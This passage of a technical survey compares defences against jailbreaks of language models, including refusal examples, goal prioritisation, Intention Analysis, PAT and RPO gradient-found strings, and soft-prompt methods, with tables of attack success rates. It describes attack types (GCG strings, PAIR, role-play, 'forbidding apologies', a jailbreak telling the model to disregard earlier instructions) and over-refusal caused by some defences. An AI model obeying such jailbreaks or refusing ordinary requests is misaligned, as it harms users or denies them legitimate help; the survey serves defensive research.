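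If λ is 0.2, the odds of H to S start at 1 to 4. If each refusal is also ten times more likely under S than under H, two refusals reduce the odds to 1 to 400, which gives the harmful part a weight of about 0.25%. The number of examples needed therefore grows only logarithmically with the safety required. But this argument leaves out the jailbreak, whose wording may shift weight back towards H.

The results varied more than the theory suggests. Wei, Wang and colleagues tested requests from AdvBench with two attacks, PAIR and a GCG string found using other models. They scored the answers by phrase matching and with HarmBench's judge, and people settled the cases where the two methods disagreed.

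| Model and attack | No defence | Self-reminder | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG | 60% | 39% | 4% |
| Vicuna, PAIR | 59% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama 2, GCG | 21% | 14% | 0% |
| Llama 2, PAIR | 26% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen, GCG | 35% | 32% | 21% |
| Qwen, PAIR | 43% | 34% | 12% |
| GPT-4, GCG | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, PAIR | 20% | 16% | 2% |

Two example refusals stopped almost all GCG attacks on Vicuna but barely affected PAIR, which writes readable prompts. The comparison with self-reminders is somewhat unfair, because Wei, Wang and colleagues put the reminder only in the system message instead of on both sides of the request. The example refusals came from AdvBench, so the test is weak evidence about other kinds of request. When GCG searched for a string with the refusals in the prompt, it still succeeded on Vicuna 75% of the time, compared with 95% without them.

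### Telling the model which goal comes first

A reminder that safety matters does not specify what the model should do when safety conflicts with being helpful. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) argues that jailbreaks exploit this gap. The paper's prompt states that safety takes priority, then gives two examples, a harmless question with a helpful answer and a harmful question with a refusal. In each example, the model writes "internal thoughts" about whether answering would break the rule before it writes a final response. The operator can hide these thoughts from the user.

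Zhang, Yang and colleagues combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions and used a trained classifier as the judge. These are the attack success rates for six of their seven models:

| Model | No defence | Self-reminder | Goal prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 21.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% |
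| Vicuna 13B | 64.5% | 51.6% | 20.8% |
| Vicuna 33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% |

Reasoning accounts for only part of the improvement. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed the internal thoughts, 10.5% of attacks on ChatGPT succeeded, so the rule and the examples were enough to stop most attacks. Adding the thoughts stopped about two-thirds of the rest. They helped most against role-play, but ChatGPT did slightly better without them against gradient-based strings and requests in unusual encodings.

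There are two explanations for why Vicuna benefits less than ChatGPT. Xie and colleagues think a reminder can work only if training has already given the model values to be reminded of. Zhang, Yang and colleagues think stronger models are better at following the defender's instructions. Tests on three sizes of Vicuna, none of which had much safety training, give some support to the second view. Goal prioritisation reduced the attack success rate by 23 points on the smallest and 49 on the largest. However, the simpler self-reminder reduced it by 12 to 14 points on all three, so size seems to help only when the prompt gives the model more guidance.

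The defence also hurt weaker models' performance on ordinary questions more. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 80 such questions with those of text-davinci-003. With the defence, Vicuna 7B's win rate fell from 72.5% to 50.0%, while ChatGPT's fell from 96.3% to 87.5%. Shorter answers may explain part of the drop.

The exact wording mattered less than it did for Kojima's sentence. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried seven versions of their prompt, with different examples or a rephrased instruction. The attack success rate averaged 4.5% on ChatGPT (standard deviation 1.8 points) and 22.5% on Vicuna 13B (standard deviation 5.8 points). In this test, an optimiser would therefore have had little room to improve the prompt for ChatGPT, but much more for Vicuna.

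### Asking for the intention before the answer

Intention Analysis, which Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, separates working out what the user wants from answering. Like Kojima's method, it calls the model twice. If S is the system prompt, U is the user's text, and I₁ and I₂ are the two instructions, the calls are

R₁ = LLM(S, I₁ + U)

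R₂ = LLM(S, I₁ + U, R₁, I₂).

R₁ is a statement of the user's intention, and R₂ is the answer that the user sees. The first instruction is to identify the essential intention "with a focus on safety, ethics, and legality" without answering yet. The second is to answer with that intention in mind while keeping to the model's own safety restrictions.

Suppose someone writes: "My neighbour is away for a month. How can I open her back window from the outside?" A model might treat this as a simple question about windows and explain how to do it. With Intention Analysis, it might write in the first call that the user wants to enter a neighbour's house while she is away, possibly without permission. In the second call, it could then suggest phoning the neighbour or a locksmith, and leave out how to force the window. If the user had mentioned a lost key and some plants that needed watering, the model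 would probably describe the intention as a favour, and might then give a fuller answer. But a burglar could add the same details, and the method gives the model no way to check its guess about the user's intention.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues tested eight models with up to five kinds of attack. The averages are as follows.

| Model | No defence | Self-reminder | Example refusals | Intention Analysis |
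|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79.0% | 48.0% | 32.4% | 2.9% |
| Vicuna 13B | 82.1% | 49.8% | 53.0% | 1.1% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 72.5% | 21.9% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| MPT 30B | 70.0% | 51.3% | 45.6% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek 67B | 60.0% | 5.4% | 29.2% | 3.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. For most of the attacks, Zhang, Ding and colleagues counted an answer as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "illegal" and "unethical". Intention Analysis tells the model to consider legality and ethics, so it makes such words more likely even in an answer that goes on to help. The evidence from hand-written jailbreaks is better, because GPT-3.5 judged those answers and agreed with human annotators about 96% of the time. On those jailbreaks,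 the rate for Vicuna 7B fell from 48.4% to 3.4%. This drop is hard to reconcile with the view that reminders can't help a model with little safety training.

Understanding the intention may not be what protects the model. When Zhang, Ding and colleagues replaced the stated intention with a meaningless placeholder or random tokens, the attack success rate on hand-written jailbreaks still stayed below 10%, though correct intentions improved the results further. They attribute the low rate with meaningless intentions to the format of the exchange. The second instruction, which tells the model to follow its restrictions, may instead account for much of the protection because it comes after the jailbreak.

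The second call increased Vicuna 7B's time per request from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds. A one-call version worked about as well on Vicuna 13B, but on ChatGLM it reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks only from 45.8% to 39.0%, while the two-call version reduced it to 6.1%. The defence lowered Llama 3's win rate on a set of general questions from 78.8% to 69.6% but slightly raised Vicuna 13B's.

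A later test was less favourable. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that Intention Analysis did poorly against complex jailbreaks on Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. In its example, the jailbreak tells the model to disregard earlier instructions, and the model skips the analysis. The example uses the one-call version, which has no separate step for considering the request before answering. Any written defence is vulnerable to such an instruction to some degree.

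### Moving the instruction into training

Developers can also train a model to reason about safety, so that the operator doesn't have to ask for it each time. Zhang, Yang and colleagues did this with goal prioritisation, pairing each harmful request in their training data with two opposite rules, one putting safety first and the other helpfulness. The model therefore had to learn to follow whichever rule it was given. Attacks on Llama 2 13B succeeded 6.6% of the time after this training, compared with 20.3% after training on refusals alone. Without the reasoning, the rate was 14.4%.

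*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a more ambitious version that OpenAI introduced for its o-series reasoning models in December 2024. The model is taught the text of written safety policies and trained to reason about which one applies to a request before drafting an answer that follows it. As BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, explains, a judge model scores the answers against the policy, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These scores replace the human ratings used in some earlier safety training. This training stores the rules in the model's weights, whereas a defensive prompt has to supply them with every request.

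*LLMs之o3*, a Chinese translation of OpenAI's paper with commentary, includes the paper's main result, that o1 combined refusing jailbreaks with answering harmless requests better than GPT-4o did. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning about policies.

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse a harmful request that they must piece together from fragments, some of them scattered through a long text. They used a lenient standard, counting an answer as unsafe only if it fully met the harmful request. Across 15 models, between 95% and 100% of answers were safe, depending on the length of the text, when the request appeared in full. When the models had to infer the request, the average was between 42% and 55%. The models could usually piece together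 harmless requests from similar fragments, so trouble finding the fragments does not explain the gap.

Fu and colleagues tested a small reasoning model with further training on *STAR-1*, a set of 1,000 examples that Wang, Tu and colleagues built to teach reasoning models to apply safety policies. The training raised the model's share of safe answers to the inferred requests from 34% to 55%. Another form of safety training, SafePATH, raised the share to 82%. Both versions also refused many more harmless requests.

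Longer reasoning also helped. With the longest texts, the share of safe answers from OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. Fu and colleagues also read the reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b. At low effort, it failed to recognise the request as harmful in 73% of cases, and in another 20% it gave a warning but complied. At high effort, these figures fell to 13% and 10%. But other researchers have found attacks that exploit the reasoning to weaken refusals.

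Fu and colleagues also added a system prompt telling the model to consider, before responding, whether the combined information could cause harm. The share of safe answers to inferred requests rose on all three models they tried.

| Model | Without the safety prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 99% |

GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, improved the most but remained the least safe. A written instruction also helped the other two models a great deal, even though they were trained to reason. It may help more than extra reasoning does, since GPT-oss-20b reached only 76% at high reasoning effort in tests with medium-length texts. However, Fu and colleagues wrote the instruction for an attack they already knew about, and it names exactly what the model has to look for. An operator who had not anticipated the attack might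 have written a more general warning, which could have worked less well.

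## How are defensive prefixes and suffixes found with gradients?

In 2024, two research groups used gradients to search for short strings of tokens that make a model refuse jailbreaks. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), which puts a 15-token prefix before the user's text. Zhou and colleagues found a 20-token suffix with a method they call Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO). Both methods swap tokens in much the same way as AutoPrompt, but they add a simulated attacker, an idea that both groups took from research on image classifiers.

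### Adversarial training

A neural network that sorts images into categories can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the usual remedy, adversarial training, as a problem with an attacker inside it:

min over θ of the average of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

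Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ stands for the network's weights, and the loss L is high when the network does badly. The attacker searches a set S of allowed changes for the change δ that raises the loss most. For example, S might let each pixel change by a small amount. The developer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image, and the two steps alternate throughout training.

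If the loss is small even for the worst change in S, no change in S can fool the network, which is a much stronger result than a list of failed attacks. But it doesn't cover changes outside S, and it depends on finding the worst change, which is too hard to do exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by following the gradient, and for a few images they restarted this search 100,000 times. The searches ended at different changes but very similar losses, so an attacker who relies on gradients probably can't do much better. Their best network for handwritten digits labelled more than 89% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the figure was only 46%.

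Jailbreaks fit this framework less well. A picture with slightly altered pixels is still the same picture, but an attacker can translate a request, reword it or surround it with pages of other text, so there is no obvious small set S to defend against. Mądry and colleagues also found that a robust network needs much more capacity than an ordinary one. A defender who changes only the prompt can't add capacity, so the 15 or 20 new tokens have to trigger refusals the model already learned in safety training.

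### What PAT optimises

PAT measures success by the probability of a fixed target answer. For an input x and a target answer y, the loss is

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x),

which is 0 when the model is certain to produce y and grows as y becomes less likely. The simulated attacker adds a string to a harmful request and tries to minimise the loss on an answer that agrees to help. The defender looks for the prefix that minimises

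α × (loss on helpful answers) + (1 − α) × (loss on refusals).

The loss on helpful answers is computed on harmless questions, and the loss on refusals is computed on harmful requests that contain the attacker's string. The prefix comes before both the questions and the requests. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the harmless questions count.

This objective has the same purpose as the score R + λH in the earlier section on prompt search, but it uses the probabilities of target answers instead of finished answers. The search therefore needs no judge and can follow a gradient. However, the loss only measures how likely the model is to produce particular sentences. A prefix could make the target refusal more likely, but the model could still help with a harmful request when its answer begins differently.

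Mo and colleagues describe PAT as a "min-min" problem, because the attacker and the developer each minimise their own loss. Adversarial training for images uses a single loss, which the attacker raises and the developer lowers. PAT needs two because a model can do something neither side wants. For instance, a prefix that made the model write nonsense would make both the agreeing answer and the refusal less likely.

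A small example shows what α does. Suppose that the search has found two prefixes with these losses:

| Prefix | Loss on refusals | Loss on helpful answers | Total at α = 0.2 | Total at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.46 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

With prefix A, the model gives the target refusal with a probability of about 82% but the target helpful answer with only 22%. With B, the probabilities are 61% and 67%. At α = 0.2, A's total is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.46, which makes it slightly better than B. At α = 0.8, B is much better. The better prefix changes from A to B at α ≈ 0.21, so a small change in the weight can determine which of two very different prefixes is chosen.

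### How PAT replaces tokens

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁶⁷ possible 15-token prefixes. PAT starts from an initial prefix and improves it one token at a time. In each round, the attacker's string gets an update towards the attacker's objective, and then the prefix gets one in four steps:

1. PAT computes the gradient of the refusal loss at each position in the prefix and lists the 256 most promising replacement tokens for that position.
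2. It makes 512 copies of the prefix and changes one token in each, choosing the position at random and the new token at random from that position's list.
3. It runs the model with each copy and computes the full objective, including the loss on helpful answers.
4. It keeps the copy with the lowest total.

The lists contain 15 × 256 = 3,840 possible swaps, so each round tries about 13% of them. The gradient in the first step comes only from refusals, so harmless questions don't affect which tokens are listed. They matter only when PAT compares the copies. The search can therefore reject a token that makes helpful answers worse, but it doesn't specifically look for tokens that improve them.

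Mo and colleagues ran 100 rounds with 25 harmful requests from AdvBench and a pool of 100 harmless questions from MS MARCO, a collection of questions people typed into Bing. Each round used 25 of the harmless questions. To get the target refusals, they gave the model the harmful requests without a jailbreak and recorded its replies. PAT thus tries to make the model answer a jailbreak as it would have answered the plain request, which works only if the model refuses plain requests.

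Testing 512 copies of the prefix on 50 inputs per round takes about 2.6 million loss calculations over all rounds, not counting the attacker's updates. The operator runs this optimisation once, and the prefix then adds 15 tokens to each user request.

The choice of α is less well supported than the rest of the design. Mo and colleagues state that a lower α generally makes the model more resistant to attack and less helpful, but their results for GCG attacks on Vicuna don't fit this pattern.

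| α | Length of prefix | Attack success rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 15 tokens | 15% | 6.22 |
| 0.25 | 15 tokens | 1% | 6.68 |
| 0.20 | 20 tokens | 4% | 5.68 |
| 0.25 | 20 tokens | 3% | 5.89 |

At both lengths, the higher α gave better results on both measures. There must be a trade-off at the extremes, since α = 0 gives harmless questions no weight, but these four results don't show one. The differences may be due to chance, because PAT picks its candidate swaps randomly and another run could easily end at a better or worse prefix. Mo and colleagues adopted the best of the four settings as their default, and the same 1% and 6.68 appear in their main comparison, so the GCG result on Vicuna makes PAT look slightly better than it is.

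### How well PAT worked

Mo and colleagues' main comparison covers five attacks. Besides GCG and PAIR, it includes AutoDAN, a gradient search that favours readable strings; TAP, which extends PAIR by exploring a tree of rewordings; and an in-context attack, which puts examples of harmful answers in the prompt. The table gives the average attack success rate for some of the defences.

| Defence | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
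|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 32.6% |
| Written safety instruction | 70.8% | 1.4% |
| Example refusals | 16.8% | 1.2% |
| RPO | 9.2% | 2.6% |
| SafeDecoding | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| PAT | 1.8% | 0.8% |

SafeDecoding changes how the model picks each token to make safety disclaimers more likely. It came close to PAT on Vicuna and matched it on Llama 2.

Optimisation brought a large gain over handwritten text only on Vicuna. On Llama 2, which had much more safety training, an ordinary written instruction came within a percentage point of PAT. The written instruction's score on Vicuna equals the undefended score for each of the five attacks, from 92% for GCG to 55% for TAP. An error in the set-up or the table seems more likely than coincidence. Even an instruction that did little for Vicuna would normally change at least one of the five results, and Xie and colleagues reduced the success rate on that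 model by 17 points with their self-reminder. Mo and colleagues also call their instruction a self-reminder, although it sits only in the system prompt and tells the model to put safety before helpfulness.

The scoring rules probably make all the defences look better than they are. For GCG, AutoDAN and the in-context attack, an answer counted as safe if it contained any phrase from a list. The list includes "I cannot" and "Sorry", but also "Hello", "As an" and "It seems", which could easily appear in a harmful answer. For PAIR and TAP, GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack, so a detailed harmful answer rated 9 would have counted as safe. The same rules applied to the undefended model, so scoring alone can't explain a fall from 70.8% to 1.8%. Still, PAT makes refusal phrases more likely, which creates the same problem as in the tests of Intention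 Analysis.

The attacks also had little chance to adapt to the prefix, because Mo and colleagues optimised the GCG and AutoDAN strings on the unprotected model. They see protection against an attacker who knows everything about the defence as an ideal rather than a practical goal. They did test stronger attackers separately, and those attackers succeeded more often.

Jailbreaks written by people were harder to stop. Mo and colleagues tested two closed models with 100 prompts that had circulated online in the first half of 2023 and 100 from the second half. On GPT-3.5, PAT reduced the success rate from 61% to 36% for the earlier prompts and from 67% to 25% for the later ones. On GPT-4, it reduced the rates from 43% to 19% and from 42% to 17%, respectively. Harmful requests in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese succeeded between 7% and 13% of the time without a defence and at most 2% of the time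 with PAT.

The paper's abstract states that PAT reduces the success of "advanced attacks to nearly 0", which is accurate for the five automated attacks. But between a sixth and a third of the jailbreaks that anyone can copy from a website still worked, possibly because PAT's simulated attacker only adds a short string of tokens to a request, while people write long scenarios and sets of rules.

### How RPO chooses what to defend against

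RPO's simulated attacker can use several kinds of jailbreak. Let p be the suffix and A(x) the set of jailbroken versions of a harmful request x. The attacker's loss, L_adv, is low when the model is likely to comply, and the defender's loss, L_safe, is low when the model is likely to refuse. RPO looks for the suffix p that minimises

L_safe(x*, p), where x* is the version in A(x) that minimises L_adv with p in place.

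RPO nests the attacker's optimisation problem inside the defender's. It finds the version of the request most likely to get past the current suffix, then changes the suffix so that the model refuses that version.

No program can search all of A(x), which contains every possible rewording, so RPO uses a small collection of known jailbreaks instead. In the first version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues used GCG and three types of handwritten jailbreak, two based on role-play and one on instructions that forbid apologies and warnings. They report that the exact selection made little difference as long as it was varied. When the jailbreak is itself a search, as GCG is, RPO runs it against the current suffix for a limited time before comparing it with the others.

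Computing L_adv for every jailbreak at every step would be expensive, so in the final version RPO does it only every 50 steps. For example, suppose that the losses for one request change as follows:

| Jailbreak | L_adv at step 0 | L_adv at step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| GCG string | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Forbidding apologies | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Role-play has the lowest loss at the start, so RPO spends the first 50 steps making the model refuse it. By then the model is much less likely to comply with the role-play, and RPO switches to the jailbreak that forbids apologies, which has become the most dangerous. RPO doesn't average over all the jailbreaks, although that would be simpler, because an average can look good while one jailbreak still works nearly every time, and an attacker needs only one. After the switch, role-play could become effective again undetected during the next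 50 steps. Working on many requests at once reduces this risk, because different requests may have different worst jailbreaks.

The search runs on Llama-2-7B for 500 steps, so the selection happens ten times. It uses 25 harmful instructions from AdvBench. RPO swaps tokens as PAT does, with 256 candidate tokens per position, but tests 64 altered suffixes at each step instead of 512.

A more important difference is that RPO's objective contains no harmless requests, which corresponds to α = 0 in PAT. Nothing in the search penalises a suffix that makes the model refuse everything, so RPO depends on the model remaining helpful by default. A survey called *SoK* (2026) later tested Llama 3.1 8B and found an over-refusal rate of 57.2% with RPO and 8.0% without it.

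Zhou and colleagues' example suffix is mostly fragments of code and punctuation, with the words "language seems scary" in the middle and "AI NOTE:" at the end. In their example, the model's reply to a request for a fake news story starts with a note on why such stories are unethical. The ending may help explain why the suffix works, because a model trained to predict text will tend to follow "AI NOTE:" with a caveat. If so, the suffix RPO produced uses competing objectives for the defence.

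Zhou and colleagues also show a case where the suffix interfered with a reply. When a user asked why cats rub against people's legs, the model remarked on a possible typing error at the end of the message before giving a good answer. It had evidently treated the suffix as part of the user's question.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose unreadable text. When they had a language model revise a readable prompt, it produced little more than rephrasings, which could stop at most a few jailbreaks. They also doubted that any single readable prompt could protect against every jailbreak.

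### How well RPO worked

The first version of the paper used Starling-7B, an open model trained on human preferences but with little hardening against jailbreaks. Zhou and colleagues tested 50 new AdvBench instructions with the four types of jailbreak used in the RPO search. They judged the answers by hand, which avoids the problems of phrase lists.

| Jailbreak | No defence | Goal prioritisation | RPO |
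|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 86% | 0% | 4% |
| Forbidding apologies | 98% | 94% | 20% |
| Role-play, one character | 84% | 80% | 0% |
| Role-play, several characters | 96% | 90% | 0% |

Goal prioritisation, which had worked so well on ChatGPT, hardly affected the handwritten jailbreaks here.

Zhou and colleagues then tried 20 jailbreaks that RPO had not used, mostly popular ones from a website where people share them. The average success rate fell from 84% to 8.66% with RPO and to 65% with goal prioritisation. This is the best evidence that an RPO suffix protects against more than the jailbreaks used in its search. But the test was easier than it sounds, because some of the 20 were GPT-4's rewordings of jailbreaks from the search, and others used the same idea of playing a character without rules.

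The final version used the two public benchmarks, JailbreakBench and HarmBench. On JailbreakBench, PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 fell from 50% to 6%, as mentioned earlier, and attacks on Llama 2 no longer succeeded. On HarmBench, the average success rate against GPT-4 fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%, a relative reduction of 18%, compared with 88% for PAIR on JailbreakBench.

The same suffix on the same model thus seems either very effective or barely useful, depending on the test. The gap has several possible causes, because one figure is for a single attack, the other is an average, and the requests differ. An average can also combine a large improvement on one attack with none on the rest. An operator can't choose which jailbreaks people will try, so the average is the better guide to how well the suffix would work in use. The paper's abstract gives only the 6%.

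Mo and colleagues compared RPO with their own method, PAT, and found that RPO reduced successful attacks, but by less than PAT did. PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 fell from 34% to 10% with RPO and to 2% with PAT. On Vicuna, RPO nearly stopped GCG and AutoDAN, but PAIR and the in-context attack each still succeeded 18% of the time. Mo and colleagues had less reason to tune RPO carefully than their own method, although they did use the number of steps, number of candidates and selection interval that Zhou and colleagues recommend.

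### Using a string on a model it was not optimised on

Both methods need gradients, so a defender protecting a closed model has to find the string on a surrogate model and copy it over as text. The closed model may split that text into different tokens from the ones the search tested.

Mo and colleagues optimised a prefix on each of four open models and tried all four prefixes on every model, with GCG as the attack.

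| Model under attack | No prefix | Its own prefix | Prefixes from the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 92% | 1% | 2–3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 36% | 0% | 0–1% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 6% | 18–28% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 0% | 6–9% |

A model's own prefix was always at least as good as any other, but prefixes from other models also gave substantial protection. The results hardly support Mo and colleagues' view that prefixes transfer better between similar models, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3. On Llama 3, attacks succeeded 6% of the time with the prefix from Llama 2, 7% with the one from Vicuna and 9% with the one from Mistral. The model under attack mattered more than where the prefix came from, since every prefix from another model did worst on Mistral.

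RPO showed a similar pattern. In the first version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues used the suffix from Starling-7B on other models. The success rate of role-play attacks with several characters fell from 20% to 0% on Llama 2 7B and from 46% to 2% on Llama 2 70B, but only from 60% to 24% on Vicuna. They suggest that the Llama models' extensive safety training makes refusals easier for a suffix to trigger. If so, a string can work on many models because they have all learned to refuse, and it will work least well on models with less safety training, which most need a defence. The low success rates of GCG attacks on Vicuna in the table above count somewhat against this explanation, though GCG strings may be more fragile than role-play.

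To protect closed models, Mo and colleagues optimised one prefix on Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 13B together. They added up the gradients and losses from both models, which is possible because the two split text into the same tokens. A string that works on two models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. These are the average success rates over the five attacks:

| Model | No defence | Written safety instruction | RPO | PAT |
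|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 42.2% | 6.4% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4 | 15.2% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 0.8% |

On GPT-4, the written instruction did slightly better than RPO, and PAT did better than both. PAT also reduced general ability less, lowering the MT-Bench score by about half a point, compared with three points for the instruction. The test was fairly weak, because the GCG and AutoDAN strings also came from open models and rarely worked on GPT-4 even without a defence.

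The first version of the RPO paper has a similar result. On GPT-4, the suffix reduced the success rates of GCG, role-play and the jailbreak that forbids apologies to 0%, but a self-reminder and goal prioritisation each did the same. Tests like these show that a string found on a small open model can work on a much larger closed one, but they can't show that it works better than a simple instruction written by a person.

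### What RPO's theory proves

Zhou and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that RPO protects against attacks that were not used in the search. They write that the protection may weaken if a new attack is stronger than those used, but an extra term in their Proposition 3.3 makes the guaranteed protection larger in that case.

The problem starts with how the argument measures protection. Give an answer a score of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is harmful. Let U(old) and U(new) be the undefended model's scores under the old attack, which RPO used in its search, and under a new one. Let D(old) and D(new) be the defended model's scores under the same attacks. The gain against the old attack is, sensibly,

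gain(old) = average of [D(old) − U(old)].

The gain against the new attack ought to be the average of D(new) − U(new). The proof instead uses

gain(new) = average of [D(old) − U(new)].

The argument leaves out D(new), which describes how the defended model behaves under the new attack. It compares a defended model under the old attack with an undefended model under the new one. A stronger attack lowers U(new) and so raises this "gain", whether or not the suffix does anything to stop the attack.

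Simple algebra then gives an exact equation:

gain(new) = gain(old) + average of [U(old) − U(new)].

Proposition 3.3 goes a step further, to

gain(new) ≥ gain(old) + q,

where q is the share of requests on which the new attack does more damage to the undefended model than the old one. This last step is wrong in general. Two requests are enough to show it:

| Request | U(old) | U(new) | D(old) | gain(old) | gain(new) |
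|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the new attack is stronger | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2: the new attack is weaker | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both gains average 0.5, and q is also 0.5, so the proposition requires 0.5 to be at least 1. The step fails because U(old) − U(new) is negative wherever the new attack is weaker, but the proposition replaces it with zero. If the scores can also take values between 0 and 1, the step also fails wherever the new attack is only slightly stronger, because the proposition replaces a small difference with 1.

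Request 1 shows the more basic fault, which correcting the inequality would not fix. Request 1's gain against the new attack is 1, the highest possible value, even if the defended model gives a harmful answer under that attack.

Zhou and colleagues write that when the old attack is stronger than the new one, the gain against the new attack is at least as large as the gain against the old. Their equation gives the opposite, because U(old) − U(new) is then negative. A smaller gain is not alarming in that case, because a weak attack does little damage for a defence to undo.

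Their final theorem, which combines the proposition with a statement about new requests, also has a mistake. It replaces q with n × P, where n is the number of requests and P is the probability that the new attack is stronger on a given request. With 100 requests and a probability of 0.2, the added term is 20, although no gain can exceed 1. Averaging over the n requests should give P.

One part of the argument, Lemma 3.2, does hold. It concerns new requests rather than new attacks. If each request can change the average gain by at most 1/n, a standard result called McDiarmid's inequality limits how far the average on a random sample is likely to be from the true average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average gain is no lower than the sample average minus

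√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

At 95% confidence, this margin is about 12 percentage points with 100 requests and 24 points with 25 requests. The requests must be a fair sample of those the model will face. To apply the result to a particular suffix, they must also be different from the requests used to optimise that suffix. Attackers choose their requests, so the first condition is doubtful in practice.

A guarantee against new attacks is possible if they are weaker in a strict sense, meaning that the old attack could have produced every prompt they can. The defended model's worst score under a new attack then can't be lower than under the old one. Mądry and colleagues sought this kind of guarantee for images. It requires the defender to have found the worst of all the prompts the old attack can produce, whereas RPO checks only a few jailbreaks every 50 steps. Ranking attacks by how often they beat the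 undefended model doesn't provide this guarantee, because a jailbreak that tells the model to ignore any text after the request might do little on its own and still disable a defensive suffix.

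## What changes when the defence is a learned vector instead of words?

PAT and RPO must produce strings of real tokens, so they test many token swaps at every step. A soft prompt consists of vectors, which gradient descent can adjust directly. Two defences take advantage of this. Directed Representation Optimization (DRO) learns one set of vectors and puts it before every request. Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization (DDPO) computes a new vector for each request and inserts it partway through the model.

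### What a written safety prompt does inside the model

DRO came out of a study of written safety prompts. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) considered two explanations for why such prompts work. A model may be unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones without the prompt's help, or it may already be able to tell them apart, and the prompt only makes it more likely to refuse.

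The experiments tested eight open models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions. The questions were generated in pairs with the same verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge, and their lengths were kept similar. Otherwise the models might have separated the two groups by format instead of harmfulness.

Each layer of a model produces a vector for each token, called the token's hidden state. Zheng and colleagues took the last token's hidden state at the top layer, which the model uses to choose the first word of its answer. They plotted these states in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which vectors vary most.

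Harmful and harmless questions formed largely separate groups even without a safety prompt. Adding one moved both groups in similar directions, towards the region where the model refuses more often, without noticeably separating them further. This supports the second explanation, and it also explains why safety prompts cause over-refusal. Llama 2 already refused all the harmful questions, and its developer's safety prompt raised its refusal rate on the harmless ones from 4% to 21%.

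These questions contained no jailbreaks, and a jailbreak might keep the model from detecting the harm. But *Minionese* (2026) describes research from 2025 in which models still represented a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that one direction is enough to control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them led to a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

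### How DRO trains its vectors

DRO first estimates the refusal direction. It reduces each hidden state x to four numbers,

g(x) = Vᵀ(x − a),

where a is the average state and V contains the four main directions of variation. It then fits a logistic regression to the model's observed refusal rates:

f(x) = w · g(x) + b.

A higher f means that a refusal is more likely, and w is the estimated refusal direction.

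Next, DRO takes the vectors of a written safety prompt and adjusts them while the model's weights stay frozen. Let d be the change in f for a given request since the start of training, and let σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). The loss is

−log σ(d) for a harmful request, and

−log(1 − σ(d)) for a harmless one.

At the start, d is 0 and both losses are 0.69. If the new vectors raise f by 2 for every request, the loss on harmful requests falls to 0.13, but the loss on harmless ones rises to 2.13. To reduce both losses, the vectors have to move harmful requests along the refusal direction and harmless requests against it, whereas a written prompt tends to move both kinds the same way.

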